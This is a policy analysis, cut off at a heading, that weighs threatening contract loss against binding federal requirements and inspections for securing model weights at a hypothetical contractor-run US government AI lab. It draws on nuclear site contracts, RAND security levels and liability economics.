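# Operator replacement versus binding federal requirements for protecting model weights at a government AI lab

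## How a contractor-run government AI lab would work, and what its operator would have to protect

The United States government owns the sites where it designs and builds nuclear weapons, but outside organisations run them. A company, university or consortium contracts with a federal agency, hires the workforce and does the work, while the agency pays for it and judges the results. The arrangement goes back to the Second World War. According to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Gallo, 2026), the government wanted scientists and engineers for the war effort, but many people thought federal rules were too rigid for recruiting them. The report traces Los Alamos and Oak Ridge to the atomic bomb project.

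Suppose the government set up an AI lab in the same way and used it to train frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time. The most valuable thing on the site would be the model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The government would own those files, but the contractor's employees would guard them. Four things could lead the contractor to guard them well: the threat of losing the contract, binding federal requirements, federal inspection, and a fee that depends on security. No such lab exists, so the evidence has to come from the nuclear sites and from what is known about cyber theft, and it applies better on some points than on others.

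### Who owns, who employs, who pays

Such a lab is usually called a government-owned, contractor-operated lab. Its sponsor is the federal agency that owns and funds the lab and oversees its work. Its operator is the company or consortium that runs it under a management and operating contract. Many of these labs are also "federally funded research and development centers", a legal category for contractor-run centers with a long-term tie to an agency. Gallo counts 41 such centers as of February 2026, including 16 under the Department of Energy. Together, the 41 centers did more than $31 billion of federally funded research in fiscal year 2024.

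The government owns the buildings and equipment throughout. A warhead part made at a lab is also plainly government property, but for data, software and trained models the contract has to specify who holds which rights. One example is a July 2026 clause in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026), the operating contract of a federal particle physics laboratory near Chicago. The clause covers only work under one funding call. It defines an "AI Artifact" to include a model's weights, and it leaves the division of rights in those artifacts to a separate agreement between the lab and its partners. Partners on proprietary projects can normally keep model data confidential for up to five years. A lab that trained frontier models for the government would need a clear rule that the weights belong to the sponsor, and most of what follows depends on that rule.

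The staff work for the operator and are not civil servants, so many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to them. This could well be the main attraction of the arrangement for an AI lab. According to *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a policy proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, AI companies frequently pay new PhDs twice the pay cap for most government workers, and pay senior researchers five times the cap or more.

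The Department of Energy's contract for two weapons plants, Y-12 in Tennessee and Pantex in Texas, illustrates how the government pays an operator. The government reimburses the operator's costs, which the contract put at about $1.78 billion for the first year. It also pays a fee, which is the operator's profit. The contract offered a fee of up to $39.9 million a year, or roughly 2.2% of the first year's cost. Three quarters of the fee was fixed in the first year. From the second year on, all of it was an award fee, which the sponsor grants or withholds after grading the operator's performance against a written plan. The operator could draw 3% of the year's award fee each month in advance, but had to return any unearned part with interest. The government kept any fee the operator failed to earn, and the operator could not earn it back in a later year.

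Contracts of this kind can end in several ways. The Y-12 and Pantex contract had a five-year base term followed by options for two, two and one more years, and the sponsor could end it by declining any of them. The sponsor could also open the contract to new bids when the term ran out (a recompetition). Federal agencies can terminate a contract early because the contractor has failed or because the government no longer wants the work, often after sending a show-cause notice, a formal demand that the contractor explain why its contract should not end. A new operator gets a transition period (four months at Y-12 and Pantex, at cost and without a fee) and takes over the same site, usually with most of the same workers.

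Sponsors are slow to use these exits. Federal purchasing rules favour long contracts for research centres, on the theory that stability attracts good people, and allow renewals of up to five years at a time. Gallo cites the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which has operated under the same contract since 1964.

### What security costs the operator

Under cost reimbursement, the sponsor pays if the operator hires more guards, buys monitoring software or installs special hardware. The operator still loses staff attention, research speed and fees it could have earned by meeting other goals, and these losses are harder to see on an invoice.

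Suppose an operator with a contract the size of Y-12's installs a new $100 million system for locking down the weights. The system costs the operator nothing directly, because the sponsor reimburses it. But suppose the system also makes every researcher wait for a second person's approval before touching a model, and the next training run finishes late. If 5% of the award fee depended on the schedule, the operator would lose about $2 million of its own profit. It would probably still be glad to have the system bought, but would resent the delays from the approval rule.

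Even when the sponsor reimburses security costs, the operator can have reasons to limit them. Reimbursement comes out of a budget that Congress sets, so money for guards may be money that the lab cannot spend on research. The contract can also reward the operator for cutting costs. The Y-12 and Pantex contract offered a share of any approved cost savings on top of the ordinary fee. Estimates in the contract put that share at about $263 million over ten years, against $399 million for the fee, and in the second, third and fourth years the estimated savings share was the larger of the two. If savings can come out of the security budget, an operator under such terms gains by spending less on protection, even though the sponsor pays for it.

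A private AI lab has different incentives. It pays for its own security, which gives it a reason to underspend. But it also owns its weights, so a theft would give a rival the product of its investment. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation whose study is the standard reference on weight security, notes that companies have always had this commercial reason to protect their models. It adds that planning security entirely within one organisation becomes a problem once the organisation's responsibility extends beyond its own finances. A company considers its own losses but mostly leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else.

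The sponsor of a government lab, not the operator, pays for security and bears the loss if model weights are stolen. The operator's incentive to prevent theft must therefore come from the contract, the law, its reputation or the conscience of its staff.

The reimbursement rule in the nuclear example would almost certainly carry over to an AI lab, since it is how the government pays for these contracts. The size of the fee might matter less, because an AI company with large revenues could want the job mainly for computing power, data or influence rather than for a $40 million fee. Such a company might also share methods between its own models and the government's, and would then have something of its own to lose in a theft. The rules allow operators to have outside business. A research center may not use its special access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts, but Gallo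 notes that this ban does not apply to the center's parent organisation.

### Why a copy is enough

Training a model means feeding it enormous amounts of data and gradually adjusting numbers called weights until its outputs are good. The final weights hold the combined result of the data, the computing power, and the researchers' improvements to the method. RAND reports estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

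Someone who steals the weights can skip all of it. According to RAND, the thief needs only two more things to run the model. These are computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word), and the architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights themselves. The stolen copy runs without the restrictions and monitoring that the original lab placed around the model. Weights differ from uranium in that the owner still has the original after a theft. However, the owner cannot get the copy back in any useful sense. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

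The architecture and training methods are secret too, but one reason to concentrate on weights is that they are easier to defend. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many people need to know it to do their jobs. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so they are slow to move, which gives a defender a chance to notice or block the transfer. Most people who use a model also don't need to read the weights, because they can work through an interface that returns answers without exposing the file.

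A government lab might also be easier to isolate than a commercial one. RAND assumes that a model has to be available online to customers at all times, which limits how far a company can isolate it, but RAND ties that limit specifically to the commercial setting. A lab serving a small number of cleared users could cut its outside connections much more thoroughly. That would depend on the sponsor wanting a closed lab, though, and current federal AI policy leans towards sharing with many partners.

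### The five security levels

Calling a lab "secure" means little without specifying the attacker, so RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that a lab at each level should be able to stop. The sizes below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks on anyone within reach | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
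| SL2 | Professionals taking an opportunity | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies and their equals | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

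The steps between levels are uneven. From SL4 to SL5, the attacker's budget grows a hundredfold, and the attacker's methods may be years ahead of anything public. RAND describes its attacker classes as thresholds along a continuum. The scale rests largely on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials, who sometimes disagreed significantly. It works best as a shared vocabulary. A claim that a lab has reached SL3 is an imprecise judgement that its defences would probably hold against a certain kind of attacker.

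A government frontier lab would have to worry about the bottom two rows of the table. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes unreleased weights as high-value targets for states that lag behind the US in computing power. It adds that if AI work sits beside nuclear work, an intruder after commercial secrets could be mistaken for a spy preparing to strike the arsenal. That might deter some attackers, but it might also turn an ordinary theft into a crisis.

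### Four ways to make the operator care

Operator replacement means ending or not renewing the contract and giving the lab to another operator. If it works, it works by deterrence, because an operator that expects to lose the whole contract after a theft has a reason to prevent one, even where no rule specifies how.

A binding requirement is a security duty that a law, a regulation or the contract imposes, with a penalty for breach. It can be prescriptive or outcome-based. A prescriptive requirement specifies which safeguard to install and how, for example that the weights must be kept on machines with no internet connection. An outcome-based requirement specifies what the operator must prevent, for example copying of the weights by an SL4 attacker, and leaves the method to the operator. Prescriptive requirements are easier to check, while outcome-based ones allow defences that nobody had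 thought of when the rule was written but require the sponsor to have a way to judge whether the operator's method works. RAND's scale can be used for either form, since each level specifies an attacker and includes a benchmark list of measures.

The tradition of contractor-run labs favours the looser form, at least for research. The Federation of American Scientists cites a panel of experts who thought the best sponsors set "the what" and let the laboratory work out "the how". That advice may not hold for security, because a failed safeguard can be harder to notice than a failed experiment.

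In a federal inspection, government staff check whether the safeguards exist and work, including through mock attacks. Inspection can support a requirement of either kind or inform a decision to replace the operator. Finally, the sponsor can tie part of the award fee to security, so that the operator loses some profit for poor protection without losing the contract. Sponsors can combine all of these measures, and the government used several at once after three protesters broke into Y-12 in 2012.

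### Whether such a lab exists

As of December 2026, there is no public record of a government-owned, contractor-operated lab that trains frontier models, or of an announced plan to build one, though a secret programme would not appear there. Some proposals and projects each have some of the parts of such a lab.

The National AI Laboratory proposed by the Federation of American Scientists is the closest in legal form. The Department of Commerce would sponsor it as a new federally funded research and development center, and an outside organisation would manage it. It would mainly test and evaluate models, find their security weaknesses, and help with standards and export controls. According to the proposal, building industry-scale models from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and evaluators can avoid that expense by experimenting on models that others have already trained.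 A small prototype might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the proposal points to the Software Engineering Institute, an existing center with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Setting up such a center takes roughly 12 to 18 months. The National AI Laboratory would therefore have the right kind of operator, but it would produce few weights that a foreign state would bother to steal, though it might hold other developers' weights for testing.

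Other proposals are similarly ambitious but do not include an operating contract. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites that call and examines a scenario in which the government has taken extreme control of frontier development. It gives security as one reason to expect government involvement, citing RAND's finding that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help.

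Nationalisation would be another route, but nobody has taken it yet. Ackerman (2026) was still arguing for it on 30 October 2026 in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. In June, Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) reported that US officials were considering a public stake in the industry. A stake differs from a government lab because a company partly owned by the government still owns its weights and still loses an asset if someone steals them.

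The largest real project is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy leads and which, as Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes it, aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. It has the sites and, increasingly, the computing power:

- Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have put $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into its consortium, as reported by Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*.
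- Argonne National Laboratory, a contractor-run federal site near Chicago, wants to build a supercomputing centre with 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. It was still asking industry and universities for ideas in July 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*.

A machine of that size on federal land would be a large step towards a government frontier lab, if the government ever chose to use it as one. For now, though, the mission's most visible models are scientific ones whose weights the Department of Energy (2026) intends to release openly, under a programme it launched in August 2026. Arcee AI is leading development of the first, Genesis-Science-1, with expertise from scientists at the national laboratories, according to the company's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific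 Research*. As RAND observes, guarding any particular copy of a model's weights has no value once the weights are public.

The closest existing example of this problem may be at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which a consortium runs for the Department of Energy. CSIS reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. Running a model requires having its weights on the machine, so a contractor-run federal site already has to protect a private company's weights. The difference from a government AI lab is that OpenAI owns these weights and has its own reasons to insist that Los Alamos protect them.

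## The case for threatening the operator with loss of its contract

The operator would not own the model weights, so the sponsor has to give it something else to lose. The contract is the largest thing the sponsor can take away.

### Why the threat might work better than a rule

The operator knows its own systems better than any inspector. During a training run, a lab saves copies of the partly trained model so that a crash does not waste weeks of computing. The operator's engineers know where those copies are, who can read them, and which old accounts are still open. A visiting inspector will learn some of this, and an official drafting rules in Washington will know very little. If the operator expects to lose the contract over the theft of any copy, it has a reason to act on everything its staff know, including things it would rather not tell an inspector.

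The economics of accident law offers a more exact version of this argument. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) considers a party that spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society does best when the total cost, x + p(x)h, is as small as possible. A party that has to pay for all the harm it causes faces that same total, so it chooses the best level of care without instruction. The court then needs to observe only the harm. Under a negligence rule, where the party pays only if it was careless, the court also has to calculate the right level of care and find out how much care the party took.

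The sponsor of an AI lab would be in the court's position. If it replaced the operator after any theft, it would not need to know how to secure a computing cluster. This policy would be harsh, since a top-priority operation by a capable state might succeed even if the operator had taken every sensible precaution. But if the sponsor excused careful operators, it would have to judge how careful they had been, and it may not know enough about security to judge that.

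Shavell also notes that a standard of care governs how carefully people do something, but usually not how often they do it. He gives research and development as an example of conduct that is hard to write into a standard. At an AI lab, a rule might require the operator to encrypt every copy of the weights. An operator afraid of losing the contract would also ask whether it needs twelve copies, or whether 300 people need access to them. The threat also applies to failures that regulators didn't foresee, because the operator could lose the contract whether the thief used a new method or an unlocked door.

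A threat of this size also reaches senior people. The 2013 contract for the Y-12 and Pantex weapons plants was worth $22 billion, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit for Congress, *Reports on the Benefits and Costs of Competing Management and Operating Contracts* (2015). The operator, Consolidated Nuclear Security, was a separate company formed by Bechtel, Lockheed Martin and two smaller firms. The Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-NA0001942* required these parent companies to guarantee the operator's performance jointly and severally, so the government could pursue any one of them for the whole. It also named a Bechtel vice president, ranking above the operator, as accountable for that performance, and barred the operator from subcontracting the guard force. The possible loss of such a contract would probably reach the parents' boards, while a missed software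 update might go no higher than a compliance office.

Finally, replacement removes a bad operator, whereas a fine leaves the same managers in charge. Operating contracts allow for replacement. Under the Department of Energy's *Special Contracting Methods* (2026), the work in such a contract is at least largely separate from the contractor's other business, and there is a need to protect the orderly transfer of people and work if the contractor changes. Most of the workforce stays, so a new operator mainly changes the leadership and its priorities. Replacement therefore helps more when the managers were at fault than when the problem was habits widespread among the engineers.

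Even the leadership may not change completely when an operator is replaced. According to a GAO timeline, the University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943 to 2005, and then a consortium, Los Alamos National Security, took over. The consortium's two leading members were the university and Bechtel.

### Shavell's four determinants

Losing a contract differs from paying damages because the operator gives up future profit and compensates nobody. But in both cases the penalty follows the harm, so the economic comparison between liability and regulation still applies. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better.

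Liability works better than regulation when private parties know more about the risk than the authority does, since the authority would set the wrong rules. The operator clearly knows more about the lab's layout and its staff's habits. But the government may know more about the attackers, because its intelligence agencies follow foreign hacking operations and keep much of what they learn secret. A sponsor that relied on replacement would therefore have to share warnings with the operator to avoid punishing it for missing threats that only the government could see.

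The operator's limited ability to pay for the harm from a theft counts against replacement. If the most it can lose is L, it will choose its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x)L, where p(x) is the probability of theft. When L is much smaller than the harm, h, it will spend too little. At Y-12 and Pantex, the ordinary fee and the estimated share of cost savings together came to about $662 million over ten years, not counting a separate fee for managing the construction of a uranium facility. The theft of a frontier model could harm the country far more, both through lost training investment and through what a hostile state might do with the copy. The parent organisations' reputations and other federal work add to L, but probably not enough to close the gap.

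In accident law, injurers sometimes escape liability because nobody sues them or can identify them. An operator could keep its contract after a theft because copying the weights leaves the original file in place, so nobody notices. Shavell thinks liability has an advantage where victims naturally see how the harm came about, and that regulation may be better where the state has to investigate to find out. Theft of weights looks more like the second case.

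Replacement compares well with binding requirements on administrative cost. The sponsor pays most of the cost only after something has gone wrong, whereas rules and inspections cost money every year at every site. Replacing an operator is expensive, but a sponsor that had to do it often would have more serious problems than the expense.

Replacing the operator therefore does well on administrative cost and some kinds of knowledge but badly on the other two criteria. Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents and that the authorities should directly constrain many activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. Theft of frontier weights is more like these hazards than an ordinary accident.

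In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that combining regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little and injurers may escape liability or be unable to pay. Supporters of replacement can fairly answer that regulators are likely to know unusually little about frontier AI, where the technology changes quickly and few federal employees have trained a large model. That is a good reason to give the threat of replacement more weight than it gets at a nuclear plant, but not to rely on it alone.

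### Future profit as a bond

An operator's expected future fees can act as a bond, which is money that someone puts up and forfeits for misconduct. The operator does not normally give the government a large deposit, but it would lose those fees if it lost the contract. As long as the fees are worth more than what it would gain by skimping on security, it has a reason not to skimp.

The operator at Y-12 and Pantex could earn up to $39.9 million a year in fees, excluding the savings share and the construction fee. At the start of the third year, an operator that expected to win every extension could still earn up to about $319 million of these fees. At the start of the tenth and last year, it could earn only $39.9 million more. The operator therefore has less to lose as the contract runs out, and near the end its good conduct depends mainly on its hope of winning the next contract or other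 federal work.

To make the threat of losing the contract strong, the sponsor has to pay the operator well and offer it a long future at the lab, because it can only take away what the operator expected to have. Keeping fees low saves public money but weakens the threat. The operator also loses only the profit above what it could earn elsewhere. A weapons contractor may have few better uses for its plant managers, but an AI company could probably move its best engineers to its own models immediately. The sponsor might therefore have to threaten an AI company with the loss of something else, such as access to the government's computing power.

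### How an operator loses its contract

The sponsor has several ways to end an operator's tenure, and they differ in how much it has to prove.

The most confrontational way to threaten the operator's contract usually starts with a show-cause notice. *Procedure for default*, a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the government-wide purchasing rules), says the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, should send one where practicable before ending a contract for default. The notice may warn that silence can count as an admission. Technical staff and lawyers must review the case before the government decides what kind of termination to use. The contracting officer must also consider the operator's excuses, whether anyone else could do the work, how long a switch would take, and how essential the operator is. An operator that is hard to replace can therefore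 keep its contract despite a serious failure.

The operator then gets time to cure the failure. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Termination of cost-reimbursement contracts for default* (2026) requires 10 days' notice in every case, which the sponsor can combine with the show-cause notice. Ten days may be enough to close an open network connection. No operator can undo a theft, but one that had fixed the vulnerability that allowed it could argue that it had cured the default. A sponsor that planned to terminate for default would want a contract that treats the theft of weights as a default that cannot be cured.

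The Department of Energy's contract for Y-12 and Pantex includes the Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard termination clause, *Termination (Cost-Reimbursement)* (2026). The clause allows the government to terminate the contract for default if the operator has not cured its failure in time. It also allows termination for convenience, without proof of fault, whenever the contracting officer decides that ending the contract is in the government's interest.

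The immediate financial difference between termination for default and termination for convenience is modest. The government pays the operator's allowable costs either way. After a default, the operator cannot charge for preparing its settlement claim, and it keeps only the share of the fee that matches the services the government accepted. Unlike under a fixed-price contract, the government cannot bill the operator for the extra cost of hiring a successor. If an appeal shows that the operator was not in default, the termination counts as one for convenience. The larger penalty is therefore the loss of future fees and a damaged record, and a sponsor that mainly wants the operator gone has little reason to fight over fault.

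The rules on government property and partial termination would matter more at an AI lab than at most sites. A departing operator has to protect the government's property and hand it over as directed, and at an AI lab that property would include the weights. The sponsor can also terminate only part of the work. At Y-12 and Pantex, the Department of Energy kept the power to give any of the work to another contractor or to federal employees. The sponsor of an AI lab could use a similar power to remove the weights from an operator's custody but let it continue the research.

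The termination rules may soon change. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Proposes Shorter Deadlines for Contractors to Submit Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026) describes a proposed rewrite. Public comments on it were due by 23 July 2026.

Declining an option to extend the contract is a quieter way to remove an operator. At Y-12 and Pantex, the Department of Energy made each extension conditional on the operator earning an annual score of at least "very good", or 80%, in the years under review and delivering at least 80% of the cost savings it had projected. The option clause had no separate test for security. A sponsor could add one at an AI lab, so that good research and low costs could not make up for badly guarded weights.

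The timing also left a gap, because the first decision came at the start of the fourth year and covered the sixth and seventh. If a theft had happened in the fifth year, the operator would already have earned two more years. The sponsor may be able to reverse such a decision. At Los Alamos, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 9*, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons programme, cut the operator's performance fee to zero and revoked an extension it had already granted.

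Shorter options let the government make the threat more often. GAO's *NNSA's Nevada Site Contract* explains that under a later contract for the Nevada nuclear site, the operator can earn five extensions of 10 to 14 months each, based on its performance. AI models can become obsolete within a year, so annual decisions would probably suit an AI lab better than decisions every few years.

When an operating contract's term ends, the sponsor can reopen it to competition. The Department of Energy Acquisition Regulation's *Award, renewal, and extension*, as it stood in December 2024, limited operating contracts to a base term of five years and a total of ten. The Department of Energy stated in May 2026 that its policy is full and open competition. Extending a contract beyond its term without competition requires a specific legal ground and the Secretary of Energy's approval. Exceptions can last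 for decades, as they have at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

An operator's past performance is supposed to count when it competes for its next contract. When NNSA compared four proposals for Los Alamos in 2018, its criteria included past performance, organisation and key staff, small business participation and cost, according to GAO. The agency took past performance seriously enough to rescind an award for the Nevada site after a merger, because, GAO reports, it had never evaluated the record of Leidos, one of the merging firms. But in a GAO study of the Department of Energy's largest competitions from 2015 to 2020, industry representatives questioned whether officials rated relevant past work fairly. If contractors think the scores are arbitrary, they have less reason to work for a good security record.

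### Who supports replacement

Federal officials have long supported competition for operating contracts, mostly to get better work for less money. In a 1997 rule, the Department of Energy said it wanted to move away from its past policies on competing these contracts. GAO reports that NNSA sought a new contract for Los Alamos in October 2017 to improve contractor performance. NNSA promised better performance and lower costs from the Y-12 and Pantex competition.

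GAO notes that the defence authorisation act for 2013 requires NNSA to report on the costs and benefits of a competition after it awards an operating contract. *DOE Error Causes Contracting Redo*, from the Project On Government Oversight, a private watchdog, called it troubling that NNSA had failed to evaluate the Y-12 bids properly, and recalled that the plant had recently fired its guard contractor after a break-in. These points support running competitions well, but they only indirectly support the view that fear of losing a contract improves security.

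According to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Award, renewal, and extension* (2026), the government is "often limited in its ability" to replace an operator, because the work is unusual and depends on continuity. Contracting officers must review each operating contract at least every five years, but the government usually replaces an operator only when it expects a meaningful improvement in performance or cost. Contracting officers must also consider how a change would affect national defence and whether qualified bidders are likely to appear. A theft of weights would be strong evidence that improvement was needed, but the sponsor would still have to believe that another operator could provide it.

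*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) sets out several ways to make private AI developers protect their systems, based on expert interviews and a study of seven security regimes in American industry. One is similar to threatening an operator with loss of its contract. The government would authorise developers for federal use only if they met security standards, and would suspend or revoke the authorisation if they stopped meeting them. The main incentive is federal business, as it would be for an operator. But a private developer that loses its authorisation keeps its weights and its other customers, while the operator of a government lab would have to leave the site and hand the weights over.

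Mitch and colleagues rate the authorisation scheme medium for security, and they rate government-enforced standards high. They reason that developers can choose not to sell to the government, which limits the scheme's coverage and how strict it can be. That weakness would matter less at a government-owned lab, where every operator has already chosen to work for the government and the sponsor owns the weights. Strict terms could still put off the companies the sponsor most wants to attract.

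## The case for binding federal security requirements and inspection

A sponsor that relies on the threat of replacement learns that the threat has failed only when somebody steals the weights, and nobody can take back a copy once it has left the site. Binding requirements and inspection let the sponsor find weaknesses and have them fixed before a theft. An inspector might discover in March that 300 people can read a file that only 20 need, and the operator would have to fix this by April, whether or not anyone had tried to steal the file.

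### Why an operator would protect the weights too little

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress think tank, Nevo argues that AI companies would bear only a fraction of the harm if someone compromised their systems. The rest would fall on other people. For example, if a foreign state planted a hidden weakness in a model to exploit in a future war, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime.

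The gap is probably wider for the operator of a government lab, because the operator doesn't own the weights. Some invented numbers show how the gap would affect a decision. Suppose a theft would cost the country $20 billion and the operator $300 million in future profit. Moving the weights to an isolated network would cut the yearly chance of theft from 4% to 2% but slow the research. The delay would cost the country $100 million a year and the operator $8 million a year in lost award fee.

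| | Country | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided each year | 2% of $20 billion = $400 million | 2% of $300 million = $6 million |
| Cost of slower research | $100 million | $8 million |
| Net result | Gains $300 million | Loses $2 million |

The operator would reject the network even if its managers were careful and calculated correctly. The sponsor could raise the operator's stake, but to close the gap completely it would have to threaten a loss of $20 billion, which few companies could cover. A requirement to install the network avoids this problem because installation no longer depends on the operator's own calculation.

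The example assumes that the sponsor knows roughly how much the network would help. The sponsor will not know this for many measures, and a wrong guess could cause delay without improving safety. The argument is strongest for safeguards that almost any security expert would want, such as limiting how many people can copy the weights.

Nevo's other reason is that American AI companies are racing each other, so a company that spends heavily on security falls behind if its rivals don't do the same. Mitch and colleagues make the same point, and add that common requirements can weaken this pressure if each firm trusts that the others have to meet them too. As evidence, Nevo cites the companies' public commitments. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even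 for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both policies date from 2025, and the companies may have tightened them since.

A government lab with a single operator would face less of this competitive pressure day to day because it would have no customers to lose, but competition would return when the contract came up for bids. A bidder that promised tight controls might also have to admit to slower research or a larger budget, and could lose to a bidder that was vaguer about security. If the sponsor's tender set the same requirements for every bidder, none could win by offering less protection.

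### How requirements bind operators at the nuclear sites

The Department of Energy sets most of its security rules in directives, which are orders to its own organisation. These bind an operator through its contract. Orders that affect contractors carry an attachment listing what the contractor must do, and a standard clause in operating contracts obliges the operator to follow every directive listed at the back. Separate orders cover the security programme as a whole, guards and physical protection, classified information, and computer security.

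The contracting officer can add a directive to the list without the operator's consent. The operator gets notice and 30 days to explain how the change would affect cost, schedule and technical work. This would suit an AI lab because the sponsor could impose a new safeguard within a month or two of learning about a new way to steal weights. A regulation usually takes a year or more, and a statute may take much longer.

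A sponsor can easily relax any requirement that it can easily add. The department can grant exemptions from its own orders, and the officials who grant them may work for the same programme that wants the research finished. A sponsor under pressure to train a better model than China's would often be tempted to grant them.

Federal inspection is a partial answer. The Department of Energy's Office of Enterprise Assessments reports to the Secretary, not to the programmes that run the sites. Its inspectors review documents, interview staff and test performance. They stage mock assaults on sites that hold nuclear material, and their computer specialists try to break into the networks, sometimes without warning the site. But the office can only report what it finds, and someone else has to act on it. An earlier version of this system did not prevent protesters from breaking into Y-12 in 2012.

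The Department of Energy can also fine an operator that breaks the rules on classified information, under Section 234B of the Atomic Energy Act and the procedures in 10 CFR Part 824. The Federal Acquisition Regulation generally stops contractors from charging fines to the government, so the operator pays them itself, whereas the government reimburses almost all of its other security spending.

The Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2016), a fact sheet, shows how small a penalty for security violations can be. NNSA, the department's weapons agency, found that B&W Y-12, a former operator of the Y-12 weapons plant, had mishandled classified information. It cited three violations, one at the most serious level and two at the next, covering the marking of classified information, its protection, and the company's checks on itself. The penalty was $240,000, about 0.6% of the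 $39.9 million that the plant's next operator could earn in fees in a single year.

NNSA then charged the company no fine. It had already cut the company's fee for fiscal year 2014 because of numerous security problems, including weaknesses in its information security programme, and it counted that cut in the company's favour. In effect, NNSA treated the fine and the fee cut as a single punishment. That may be fair to the contractor, but it means the enforcement action added no financial deterrent beyond the fee cut. It did add a public finding of fault in January 2016, when another company was already running the plant. Such a finding can still hurt the parent companies when they bid for other work.

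This penalty system would apply to an AI lab only if the Department of Energy sponsored the lab and classified the weights. Part 824 covers classified information, and the power to impose its penalties belongs to that department. The government can classify information it owns or controls, so weights that belong to the sponsor would qualify if their disclosure could damage national security. If the Department of Commerce sponsored the lab instead, as the Federation of American Scientists suggests for its National AI Laboratory, Congress would have to create a similar power or Commerce would have to write penalties into the contract.

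### Mock attacks on power reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial power reactors, has the best-known federal programme for testing whether security works. Since 2005, federal law has required it to hold "force-on-force" exercises at each power reactor site at least once every three years. The NRC defines a "design basis threat", the attacking force that a plant must be able to defeat, and keeps the details secret. A team of mock attackers with laser-equipped weapons tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. If the team succeeds, the plant must fix the weakness promptly.

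The exercises make an outcome-based requirement enforceable. The NRC can watch what happens when people try to get past a fence or a guard force, so it doesn't have to decide in the abstract whether the fence is high enough or the guard force large enough.

The same could be done with model weights. The sponsor could put a dummy file on the lab's cluster, as large as the real weights and behind the same controls. A federal team would start with an ordinary researcher's account and try to move the file to a machine outside the lab. The test would show clearly whether the file got out and whether the operator's staff noticed the attempt. Inspectors could also record how much of the file had left before anyone reacted.

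Nevo proposes something close to this. Under the plan, the government would own extremely secure AI data centres and run them through partnerships similar to the Department of Energy's laboratories. This is one of the closest published plans to a contractor-run frontier lab. Construction would cost tens of billions of dollars. Every quarter, teams led by the National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems. They would break in physically, deceive staff, and exploit zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. Some tests would give the attackers an insider's login. The operator would then have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

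Testing every quarter makes more sense for an AI lab than testing every three years, because engineers change the lab's software every day, whereas a reactor's walls and gates change slowly. A good result from January may no longer reflect the lab's security by June.

The reactor programme has had weaknesses that could easily recur at an AI lab. Plants know weeks in advance that an exercise is coming, because some guards must keep protecting the site while their colleagues fight the mock attackers. In 2004 the industry's trade association hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the attackers, although Wackenhut also guarded many of the plants. A sponsor that let the operator choose its own testers would create a similar conflict of interest. Cyber tests need less warning because they carry little risk of an accidental shooting.

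The analogy is weakest on who the attacker is. NRC rules do not require a reactor's owner to defend against an attack by an enemy state, which remains the job of the armed forces. Foreign states are the main concern for frontier weights, but the armed forces do not shield the lab's network from their hackers. The exercises are also much smaller than the threat. A few dozen people working for a few weeks can show that a lab is vulnerable, but if they fail to break in, the lab may still be vulnerable to a thousand experts working for years. The exercises are therefore more useful for identifying an operator with poor security than for certifying that an operator's security is good.

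### What RAND learned from other industries

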